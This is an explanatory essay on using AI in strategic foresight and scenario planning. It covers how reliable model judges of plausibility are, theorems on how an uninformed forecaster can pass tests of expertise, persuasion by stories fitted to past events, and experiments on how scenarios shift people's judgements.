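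The people in the 2024 study also barely agreed with one another. Their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging over more people helps. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.07, this is 0.31 for six raters and 0.73 for 36, which is about how many rated each of the 18 test stories. The judge therefore had a fairly stable average to match in the final test. But one reader can still find a story obvious while another finds it absurd, so the average may not reflect how a single reader, such as a minister, would see it.

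The program also used the judge's plausibility score as a filter, discarding a package if a story scored below 3 out of 5, but this happened less than 0.1% of the time. The human experts' review removed much more. When the researchers told the program to ignore costs, which also switched off the experts' veto, 67% of its runs recommended at least one measure that the experts considered legally or technically unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. Barnett and colleagues say that their scores measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that policymakers should evaluate the results by other means.

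### Agreement without accuracy

La Malfa and colleagues used a model to judge all 8,356 of their scenarios. They chose Google's gemini-3-flash because an OpenAI model had written the scenarios and models tend to favour their own output. Its average plausibility rating was 4.81, compared with the workers' 4.03. To check the judge's consistency, they had OpenAI's gpt-4o, from the same family as the model that wrote the scenarios, rate 370 of them again. The two judges rarely gave exactly the same score, but they agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time once the researchers reduced the scores to positive, neutral and negative.

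The 98.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who rate almost everything highly will often agree by chance. An average of 4.81 means the first judge gave at least nine scenarios in ten a 4 or a 5. If two judges each called 99% of scenarios positive and independently chose the other 1% at random, they would agree about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. With a at 98.9% and c at 98%, kappa would be only about 0.45, though the real figure depends on how often each model gave low scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of model judges in general, tested 54 models using both correlation and kappa. Correlation alone can mislead because a judge that scores everything one point higher than people do still correlates perfectly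 with them. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The human raters in that study had an average kappa of 0.80, so the models had a shared human judgement to match, which the raters of the 2024 stories hardly had.

Even if a judge matched people's ratings perfectly, the minister would learn only what people think. If the officials overlook that a reactor takes much longer than five years to build and rate a five-year schedule as plausible, a judge tuned to their ratings will rate it as plausible too. If the match is imperfect, the judge's accuracy remains almost entirely unknown. Suppose human plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with how closely scenarios later matched events, which would be remarkably good. A judge that correlated at 0.62 with those ratings could then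 correlate with events at anywhere from −0.26 to almost 1. Nobody can narrow this range until there are outcomes to compare with the ratings, which for the media stories means waiting until 2029.

The judge in the workplace study may have rewarded familiarity. It scored the scenarios at 1.80 out of 5 for originality, while workers gave them 2.96, and La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model recognised patterns from its training. The researchers also added 222 real incidents and 11 documented failures of AI agents to the collection, which led them to create a category for geopolitical and security risks. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in that category, a gap that rating the scenarios could not have revealed.

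### Faster drafts and better discussions

The evidence that AI saves time is more convincing, though most of it comes from people who use or promote the method. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports a survey of foresight experts in which 39% named time efficiency, the most frequently cited benefit. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time it took to produce the stories and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work at those companies. The estimates are believable, since models write quickly, but they leave out the time spent checking the material.

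The Borås project also measured engagement with a survey after the workshop, which six of the ten managers answered. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that ChatGPT had added value and 3.8 to the statement that helping to create a scenario had given them a sense of ownership. No comparison group worked without AI, so the workshop itself may explain these scores.

Persson and colleagues also asked the six managers which of the four scenarios best captured the possible future, and three chose one they had helped create. The researchers took this as a sign that creating a scenario does not bias people towards it. But each manager had helped create only one of the four, so choosing at random would have produced one or two such answers, and six replies are too few to show whether the bias exists. If it does, the sense of ownership that makes managers more likely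 to use a scenario could also make them less likely to doubt it.

At Fazer, the scenarios changed what managers discussed. Managers had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, and one scenario made them consider what would happen if their suppliers' crops failed and the countermeasures did not work. That was useful even if the scenario turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't show that Fazer now buys its ingredients more wisely.

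## Formal results on testing an adviser

None of these projects could compare its scenarios with what later happened. Even a long record of outcomes may not show whether an adviser, human or AI, knew anything. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem since the 1990s and found that, for a large class of tests, an adviser who knows nothing about the subject but knows how the test works can be almost certain to pass.

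### How to pass in ignorance

Suppose an adviser tells the minister every Monday how likely the neighbouring country is to cut its electricity exports that week. A simple test compares the adviser's average forecast with the share of weeks in which the neighbour did cut exports, and fails the adviser if the two are far apart after a year. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how an adviser who knows nothing about the neighbour can pass this test. The adviser keeps a running total of past forecasts and a count of past cuts. If the total is below the count, the adviser forecasts 100% for the next week. If it is above, the adviser forecasts 0%, and if they are equal, as at the start, 50%.

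If the neighbour cuts exports in the first two weeks but not in the third, the adviser's forecasts for those weeks are 50%, 100% and 100%. These add up to 2.5, more than the two actual cuts, so the fourth forecast is 0%. Whatever the neighbour does, the sum of the forecasts and the number of cuts never differ by more than 0.5. After 52 weeks, the average forecast is therefore less than one percentage point from the share of weeks with cuts.

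Calibration is a stricter test because it checks each forecast value separately. A hostile neighbour could ruin the calibration of any adviser who follows a fixed rule by cutting exports whenever the rule gives a cut less than a 50% chance and leaving them alone otherwise. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an adviser who randomises can become well calibrated against any sequence of events.

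One way to do this uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%. Suppose the neighbour has cut exports in 45% of the weeks with a 40% forecast and in 45% of the weeks with a 50% forecast. The first value has been too low and the second too high, so the adviser tosses a coin to choose between them. A cut would worsen the record of the 40% forecast and improve that of the 50% forecast, and a week without a cut would do the reverse. The neighbour doesn't know how the coin will land, so it can't reliably make the records worse. Unless some value already matches its record, the adviser can find two adjacent values like these, because 0% is never too high and 100% is never too low. Over many weeks, the calibration error shrinks to roughly what the rounding causes.

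In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, so Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise. It ranks these two correctly, but a minister who doesn't know how predictable the neighbour is can't work out how well a true expert would score, and therefore what score to demand. Someone who knows that a coin is fair also scores 0.25 on its tosses, and nobody could do better.

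### The general theorems

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes well beyond calibration. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains that his result applies to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes an adviser who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant adviser who knows the test can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, however events turn out. For example, if the test fails true experts no more than 5% of the time, the ignorant adviser can pass at least 95% of the time.

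The proof treats the test as a game between the adviser and Nature. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the adviser could repeat them and would probably pass, because the test accepts true probabilities. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves in such a game does not matter when both sides can randomise, under some technical conditions. The adviser can therefore choose forecasts at random in a way that is just as likely to pass, without knowing Nature's probabilities.

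Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to all future-independent tests that accept the truth. A test is future-independent if its verdict at any date depends only on events and forecasts up to that date. Two advisers who made identical forecasts up to 2030 must get the same verdict in 2030, even if they disagree completely about 2031. Any test of an adviser who gives one forecast a week is future-independent, since the tester has no later forecasts to examine.

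Penalties don't screen out ignorant advisers either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays the adviser now and punishes them if they later fail the test. If every true expert would accept the contract, so would an ignorant adviser, even one who judges it by its worst case.

In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) lets the tester examine an infinite record of weekly forecasts. The ignorant adviser can still pass any "Borel" test, a class that includes every test anyone is likely to write down. Shmaya found two kinds of exception, neither of them useful to a minister. One relies on exotic sets whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, and the other concerns events that no finite record can settle, such as whether the neighbour will cut exports infinitely many times.

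Some tests do catch ignorant advisers. They require a whole theory from the adviser at the start, with a probability for each week after every possible history. The tester can then reject the theory partly for what it implies about events that haven't happened yet. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that such tests can work. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, found that even under these tests an ignorant adviser can delay rejection for any number of periods the adviser chooses in advance. If a scenario runs to 2041, a delay of fifteen years would be enough to avoid rejection until it ends.

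To game a test, the adviser must know which test it is, or at least the odds that the tester will pick each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every acceptable test, so a tester whose choices are truly unpredictable keeps some ability to detect an uninformed adviser. The theorems prove only that winning strategies exist. A short program can produce calibrated forecasts, but Shmaya's proof doesn't construct a strategy, and for some tests finding one might take more computing than any adviser has. The theorems show that a pass is weak evidence of knowledge if the adviser had a reason to game the test, but they don't show that any AI system is doing so.

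### What the tester has to assume

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of a reasonable-looking test that an ignorant adviser can easily pass. A coin that may or may not be fair is tossed ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences, each with a probability of 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. The adviser states a probability for every sequence in advance and passes if the one that occurs was given a probability above 1/1,024. An adviser who knows nothing about the coin can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible and give each of the others 1/1,023. This adviser fails only if the chosen sequence comes up, so the probability of passing is 1,023/1,024.

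The tester could respond by requiring the adviser to have given the observed sequence at least four times the probability that a fair coin would give it. Because the adviser's probabilities must add up to 1, they can be that high for at most a quarter of the sequences. No ignorant strategy can then guarantee more than a 25% chance of passing. An expert who knows that the coin lands heads 90% of the time passes if at least eight tosses are heads, which has a probability of 93%. But an expert who correctly says that the coin is fair always fails.

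The test now works because the tester has ruled out some possible truths in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for a test that excludes any theory whose forecasts are too often close to 50%. Pomatto works out in general which restrictions are enough. An ignorant adviser passes by hedging, in effect reporting an average of everything that might be true. If that average is a permitted theory, the tester can't reject it.

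Suppose everyone knows that the neighbour cuts exports either in 80% of winters or in 20%, independently from year to year. After ten winters, the tester accepts the 80% theory if there were at least six cuts, accepts the 20% theory if there were at most four, and rejects both if there were exactly five. An expert who knows which theory is true passes 97% of the time. An ignorant adviser can't hedge by saying 50%. If he picks one of the two theories at random, he passes about 49% of the time.

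With more than two permitted theories, a lucky guess can become much less likely. Pomatto proves that the tester can make an ignorant adviser's guaranteed chance of passing arbitrarily small only if some average of the permitted theories is almost completely different from each of them. This condition holds for Markov processes, in which the chances for the next period depend only on the present one. It fails for some broad classes, including the set of all theories.

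The economist Colin Stewart gives the tester a prior, meaning a probability for each process that might be generating the events. Useful tests are then generally possible if true experts are allowed a small probability, under that prior, of failing. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) requires the expert to name a date by which he or she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. This test works for the standard processes used in statistics, but again not if any process could be generating the events.

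These replies are good for weather forecasts or weekly power supplies, where long records support the assumptions, but less helpful for a fifteen-year scenario about several governments. If the minister wrongly rules out some futures, the test will reject an adviser who correctly forecasts them.

### Comparing advisers

A minister who dismisses an adviser must still decide about the reactors. *On comparison of experts* (2017) notes that someone in this position will turn to another expert or to their own intuition. It may therefore be more useful to ask which of several advisers is better informed. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that comparing experts reverses the impossibility result, but Pomatto notes that they assume at least one of the experts is informed.

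*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) presents a test of whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. Suppose two advisers forecast each week whether a neighbouring country will cut exports. One says 50% every week, while the other says 90% in half the weeks and 10% in the rest, and both are calibrated overall. In the weeks when the second adviser said 90%, the neighbour cut exports 90% of the time, so the first adviser's 50% was too low. The first adviser therefore fails the test, and the second passes. A true expert, who knows the actual probabilities, is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do. False experts fail unless the actual probabilities belong to a small set of exceptions.

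Feinberg and Stewart have a similar test for cases where none of the advisers is a true expert. Several false experts cannot all manipulate it at once, but it fails some true experts. The best of the minister's advisers could also still be a poor one. Three language models trained on much the same text may agree nearly every week, which leaves few disagreements for the test to use.

Comparative tests also need outcomes, and a plausibility check has none. Foster and Vohra point out that a test that must decide after one period, and must accept the truth, can do little but pass everyone. Before the first outcome, such a test must pass everyone. An official who rejects the minister's scenario in 2026 is therefore relying entirely on assumptions about what can happen. Those assumptions may be good, as when an engineer knows how long reactors take to build, or wrong, as they were at NASA's Johnson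 Space Center. Methods that replace outcomes with other people's answers, such as reciprocal scoring, rely instead on assumptions about those people.

### Stories fitted after the fact

Readers can judge a scenario by how well it explains the past, since they can't compare it with the future. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who takes advantage of this. The persuader and the receiver know the same facts, and the persuader offers a story, or "model", that implies how likely those facts were. The receiver adopts the model if it makes the facts at least as likely as the receiver's existing explanation does, and then uses it to predict what will happen next.

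If someone has tossed a fair coin ten times, the true explanation gives the resulting sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A rival story says that hidden forces made every toss come out as it did, which gives the sequence a probability of 1. The receiver prefers the rival story by more than a thousand to one.

This would not fool a receiver who considered all the stories the persuader could have told. There were 1,024 of them before the first toss, one for each possible sequence. Someone who believed in hidden forces and spread that belief evenly over the stories would have given the actual sequence a probability of 1/1,024, the same as its probability under a fair coin. The tosses are therefore no evidence for hidden forces, but they look like strong evidence to a receiver who hears only the story that fits.

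A perfect fit has a cost for the persuader, though. If the past was bound to happen whatever the state of the world, it reveals nothing about that state. Bayes' rule gives the exact limit:

new belief in a state = old belief × (probability of the facts in that state) / (overall probability of the facts)

A story's fit is the overall probability it gives the facts. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by a fraction with the fit as its denominator and another probability as its numerator. Since the numerator can't exceed 1, no belief can grow by a factor of more than 1/fit. A story with a fit of 0.5 can at most double a belief, and one with a fit of 1 changes nothing.

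But the persuader only has to beat the explanation the receiver already has. Suppose the persuader wants the receiver to expect heads on the eleventh toss, and says that this particular run of ten always comes before heads and never before tails. If the receiver starts at 50% for heads, the story's fit is 0.5, which is still 512 times that of the fair coin. The story raises the receiver's belief in heads to 100%.

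The receiver is safer when the facts are few and unsurprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor who thinks that 20% of funds are good, and whose own explanation gives a fund's high returns last year a 35% probability. The investor will accept a broker's story only if it gives those returns at least the same probability, so the story can raise the investor's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57%. Thirty years of energy policy are more like the coin tosses, because any honest account gives such a detailed history a tiny probability, and a tailored story can easily fit better.

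More facts help the receiver only if they are hard to reinterpret. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) finds a similar limit for persuaders who choose which variables to reveal. They can't make the receiver reverse cause and effect if the receiver's own data already show which is which.

A tailored story can be more ordinary than hidden forces acting on a coin. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. If one unknown chance of success applied to all five, and every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, this record had a probability of 1.7% and the next company has a 57% chance of success. Under a persuader's story that something changed after the second company, the record's probability rises to 8.3% and the next company's chance of success to 80%.

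The same numbers apply if the neighbouring country finished two joint projects on time and the next three late. An AI-written scenario that attributed the late projects to a change of government would fit this record five times better than the simpler account, even if the government had nothing to do with the delays. It would also raise the estimated chance of a late cable from 57% to 80%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a fairly naive receiver, who cannot think of rival stories and ignores the persuader's motives and freedom to choose a story after seeing the facts. Their main results still hold when they make the receiver more sceptical. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory with people who played advisers and investors. Both groups saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. Advisers said when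 the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. Some had an incentive to make investors too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Stories that fitted the record better influenced investors more. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true process, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The researchers tested three changes to the set-up as possible protections, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth. A rival story that fitted well did make advisers' claims less biased.

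That last finding suggests that a minister should ask for rival scenarios, but the theory gives a reason not to expect too much from them. Competition favors the story that makes the past look most inevitable, and a story that fits perfectly leaves beliefs where they started, so the minister may learn nothing from facts that should have changed their mind. Aina studies a persuader who must offer one or more stories before knowing what the receiver will observe. A set of contrasting scenarios is similar, because one of them may seem to explain whatever happens next.

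### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

Finding a persuasive story takes computation, by a brain or a machine, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats that computation as a key part of what makes persuasion difficult. With a language model, a person can easily generate 100 scenarios and keep the one that reads best. How much this improves accuracy depends on what makes one draft look better than another.

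Suppose a draft's apparent quality is its accuracy plus its style, where style means anything that impresses the reader without making the scenario more accurate. Assume that accuracy and style, both measured relative to the average draft, are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and s. Apparent quality then has a variance of 1 + s² and a standard deviation of √(1 + s²).

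Accuracy accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in apparent quality. A draft that looks better than average by an amount y is therefore more accurate than average by y/(1 + s²), on average. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft looks better than average by about 2.5√(1 + s²). Multiplying this by accuracy's share gives the expected gain in accuracy:

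2.5√(1 + s²) / (1 + s²) = 2.5 / √(1 + s²)

The gain is about 1.8 standard deviations of accuracy if style varies as much as accuracy (s = 1), and about 0.8 if style varies three times as much as accuracy. The table shows how the gain changes with the number of drafts, in the same units.

| Drafts | Accuracy gain, s = 1 | Accuracy gain, s = 3 | Style gain, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
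| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

With s at 3, the best of 100 drafts looks 7.9 standard deviations better than average, but nine-tenths of that is style. Selection has widened the gap between how convincing the advice is and how correct it is. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 adds about 0.2 to accuracy and about 2 to style. The winner is still a better choice than a random draft, as long as the reader doesn't assume it is as good as it looks. RLHF also favours whatever impresses raters, though only experiments can show how much of that is accuracy.

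This calculation can overestimate or underestimate the gain if style and accuracy are correlated. With a correlation of r between them, the gain from 100 drafts is 2.5(1 + rs)/√(1 + s² + 2rs). For s = 3 and a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because careful thinkers also write well, the gain rises to about 1.7 standard deviations. At −1/3 the gain is zero, and at −0.5 the best-looking draft is on average about half a standard deviation less accurate than a random one. A negative correlation is quite possible with scenarios, since a draft often reads more smoothly if it leaves out planning disputes and construction delays.

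The gain also shrinks if a few drafts have exceptional style. Suppose s is about 1 for most drafts, but two of the hundred have openings so striking that either would beat all the rest. The reader is then choosing between those two drafts, and the expected gain in accuracy falls from 1.8 to about 0.4. Such drafts would be extremely rare if style were normally distributed, but nobody has shown that it is.

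Finally, selection helps only when drafts differ in accuracy, and drafts from one model may share most of their errors. If all 100 drafts assume that a reactor takes five years to build, the minister will get a five-year schedule whichever draft they pick. If three-quarters of the variance in accuracy came from strengths and errors common to every draft, the gain with s = 1 would fall from 1.8 to about 0.6.

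## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Psychologists were testing how easily a good story sways readers decades before language models existed. They used scenarios written by people, so the errors they found are ones the minister's officials would make when judging any draft, AI-generated or not.

### Adding a cause

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the probabilities of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

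Tversky and Kahneman described this experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the best-known paper on the conjunction fallacy. They found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. Those who read about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a 3.1% chance on average, while those who read about an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, gave it 2.2%.

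The forecasters' answers can be defended, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and someone who hadn't thought of Poland could sensibly raise their estimate when reminded of it. The mistake would then be the 0.14% estimate, which left out a serious risk. The experiment can't show which estimate was further off. That matters to a minister, who needs to know whether the scenario corrected an oversight in the first estimate or created a false alarm in the second.

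This defence doesn't work when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 other students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the longer statement said that he had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55. In that version, age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

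According to Tversky and Kahneman, an added motive or cause is most persuasive when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. In another question at the congress, adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. They suspect the effect was smaller because people think of prices anyway. The delayed cable in the minister's scenario would probably have more influence, since it is a believable cause of a shortage and many readers wouldn't have thought of it.

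Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the error appears in 80% or more of judgements about some events but very rarely in judgements about others. Tversky and Kahneman reduced it with small changes to the heart attack question. When students estimated percentages, 65% made the error. This fell to 31% if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% if the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11%. Officials could ask in how many of 100 possible futures the cable is late, and in how many it is late and a shortage follows. Nobody knows whether this works as well for futures, which are harder to picture as a group of 100.

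Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, it is easy to write a plausible scenario in which parliament approves a reactor programme, the builders keep to schedule and the power arrives. The programme could also fail because of a cracked component, a strike, a bankrupt supplier or many other causes, but each is too unlikely to merit its own scenario.

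### Imagining it

A scenario may make an event seem more likely to readers even without explaining its cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking students to also explain the imagined event had no additional effect.

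*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews studies in which explaining or imagining a possibility made people more confident that it was true. Koehler proposes that, to do either, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and assess how well it accounts for the evidence. Koehler argues that any task requiring this assumption is enough to increase confidence.

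If so, the plausibility check may itself cause some of the problem. To check whether the minister's scenario is coherent, an official has to suppose that the cable is late and the winters are cold, and then see whether a shortage follows. Doing this may make the official think a shortage is more likely, even if the scenario contained no new facts. No experiment described here tested officials doing this, but the task closely resembles the ones Koehler reviewed.

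One remedy is to explain a second outcome as well. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained two possible outcomes of an event showed less of this bias than people who explained one, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. This is some of the best evidence for reading several scenarios together.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

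Considering a set of scenarios can also make people's probabilities inconsistent. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider the futures of Canada and Japan. When the experts broke broad possibilities down into detailed scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The people most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, found it easier to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit.

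The minister's officials could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they first give a 20% chance to a shortage by 2041 and 80% to no shortage. They then read four scenarios, in which the main cause of the shortage is a late cable, a reactor fault, a gas embargo or a failed grid upgrade, and give each a 10% chance. Together these imply at least a 40% chance of a shortage, but if nobody has made the officials reconsider the 80%, their probabilities add up to 120%.

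The total shows that there is an error but not where it is. The original 20% may have been too low, or each of the four stories may have seemed more likely than it should. Rescaling the numbers would make them coherent but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### Three workshops on American freight

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* says there is almost no evidence of scenario planning's effects beyond companies' anecdotes. In one anecdote it cites, a scenario called "Brave New World" helped persuade the delivery company UPS to buy Mail Boxes Etc., with its 3,500 shops, in 2001.

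*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) explains that the few early experiments had conflicting results. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less certain. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Neither study involved people making long-range decisions in their own field.

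Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at US transport agencies, which wanted advice on freight investments for the next 30 years. The participants included heads of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The agencies chose the investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and told participants that their views would inform real plans.

A few days before the workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need in that future. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in the scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then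 answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon hearing about the other scenarios, and answered the questions a third time.

Seeing all the scenarios barely changed experts' overall confidence, but many of their individual judgements changed. At the first workshop, held at a state transport department, experts judged 16 investments, and the share of judgements that were "highly certain" was 46% both before and after. At the second, held at an ocean port, experts judged 15 investments, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Between the first and last questionnaires, 55% of judgements changed at the first workshop and 70% at the second, counting a change in either the expert's advice or their confidence in it. Support for the investments also fell at the first workshop, from 80% of judgements to 73%.

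After the morning session, the experts' views had shifted to match their assigned scenario. At the port, 63% of the judgements that changed moved in favour of an investment when the group had found it useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful.

Experts who were most certain at the start were less likely to change their minds. At each workshop, only about 36% of their judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 56% of all judgements at the first workshop and 71% at the second. This may be partly an artefact, since someone already certain that an investment is right can't become more favourable to it.

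The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios made experts prefer flexible plans. The 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure, the most flexible.

| Strategy | Chosen before the workshop | Chosen after all the scenarios |
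|---|---|---|
| Option 1, specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, money set aside | 7% | 11% |

Half the choices were still for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that experts may have thought American infrastructure was so poor that some projects couldn't wait. Even so, a change of 15 percentage points in one day is substantial. A minister who reacted the same way might ask for an option to cancel some of the reactors.

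None of the workshops had a control group. Some people change their answers when they take the same questionnaire twice, and the rate of change may have been higher at the port partly because its scale had seven levels of confidence instead of four. Random changes wouldn't explain why opinions moved in line with the scenarios, but a wish to be consistent might, because the experts said publicly which investments were useful in their scenario just before they judged whether the agency should make them. The statistical tests also treated each judgement as independent, although the 351 pairs of answers at the third workshop came from only 27 people. The results are therefore less certain than their very small p-values suggest.

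### When a balanced pair does harm

The minister could ask for one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario and hope they balance out. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, using 68 business students taking a forecasting course. The students saw 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets, forecast demand for the following week and decided how many of each to produce. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, such as one in which good reviews raised demand and one in which a supplier dispute threatened production.

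The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those with strongly worded ones. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions, mainly because their forecasts were worse.

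People forecasting from a graph tend to give too much weight to the latest figure, and the scenarios seem to have made this worse. For the steadier products, when last week's sales were above average, each extra unit raised forecasts by about 1.1 units among students without scenarios and 1.5 among those with them. Goodwin and colleagues think that students who saw a recent rise believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one, and did the reverse after a fall. The scenarios also didn't make students allow for more variation in demand, which nearly all of them underestimated with or without scenarios.

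Yet the students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for realism and usefulness in making forecasts. The minister's officials could also call an AI-written pair of scenarios realistic and helpful even if the scenarios had a similar effect on their forecasts.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because by design nothing in them affected demand. A real dispute with a supplier might well have reduced sales, so a student who read about one had reason to lower the forecast. The results therefore show what happens when scenarios are believable but irrelevant. The students were also forecasting sales for the following week, and the recent past is a much better guide to next week than to 2041.

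### A planning exercise with no measurable effect

Planners also say that scenarios help organisations respond quickly to change. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) reports on scenario projects run in four organisations for about four months. At the beginning and end, 42 participants rated how well their organisation set strategy, noticed changes, tested ideas and carried them out. No average rating changed by more than about 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 6, and no change was statistically significant.

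The study was small, but its confidence intervals make an average change of more than about a third of a point unlikely. But it had no comparison group, and it measured opinions about agility, not agility itself. People might rate their organisation lower after a useful exercise that showed them how slowly it reacts. The final survey took place at the end of the last workshop, before anyone had time to make decisions differently.

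### How the format affects plausibility

Ricarda Schmidt-Scheele's *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020) examines how people judge plausibility, drawing on philosophy of science, psychology and narrative theory, and includes an experiment with scenario readers. She found that readers' judgements depend on the method behind a scenario and how it is presented, as well as on what they already believe. A future can therefore seem more or less plausible as a story than as a table of interacting factors.

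Because a scenario's format affects how people judge it, the minister can run an easy test. A language model can turn the same scenario into a story, a list of assumptions and a diagram of causes, and different officials can judge each version. If those who read the story accept it but those who read the list object, the storytelling probably made the scenario more persuasive. Even if the officials agree across all three formats, the scenario could still be inaccurate.

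### Can several scenarios correct one another?

Defenders of scenario planning can accept much of this evidence. They don't recommend relying on a single story, and they could say that the experts at the port were supposed to be absorbed in one future before hearing about the others. Schoemaker suggested that the method works because of the conjunction fallacy. People are usually too sure that the future will resemble the present, and detailed stories make unusual futures seem likely enough to consider.

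Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) doubt this explanation in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, partly because their own experiment also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's results and partly because the transport experts became no less confident. Schoemaker objected that they had misrepresented the transport study. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) replied, under the same title, that they had said only that the study "did not replicate" his findings, not that it found the opposite.

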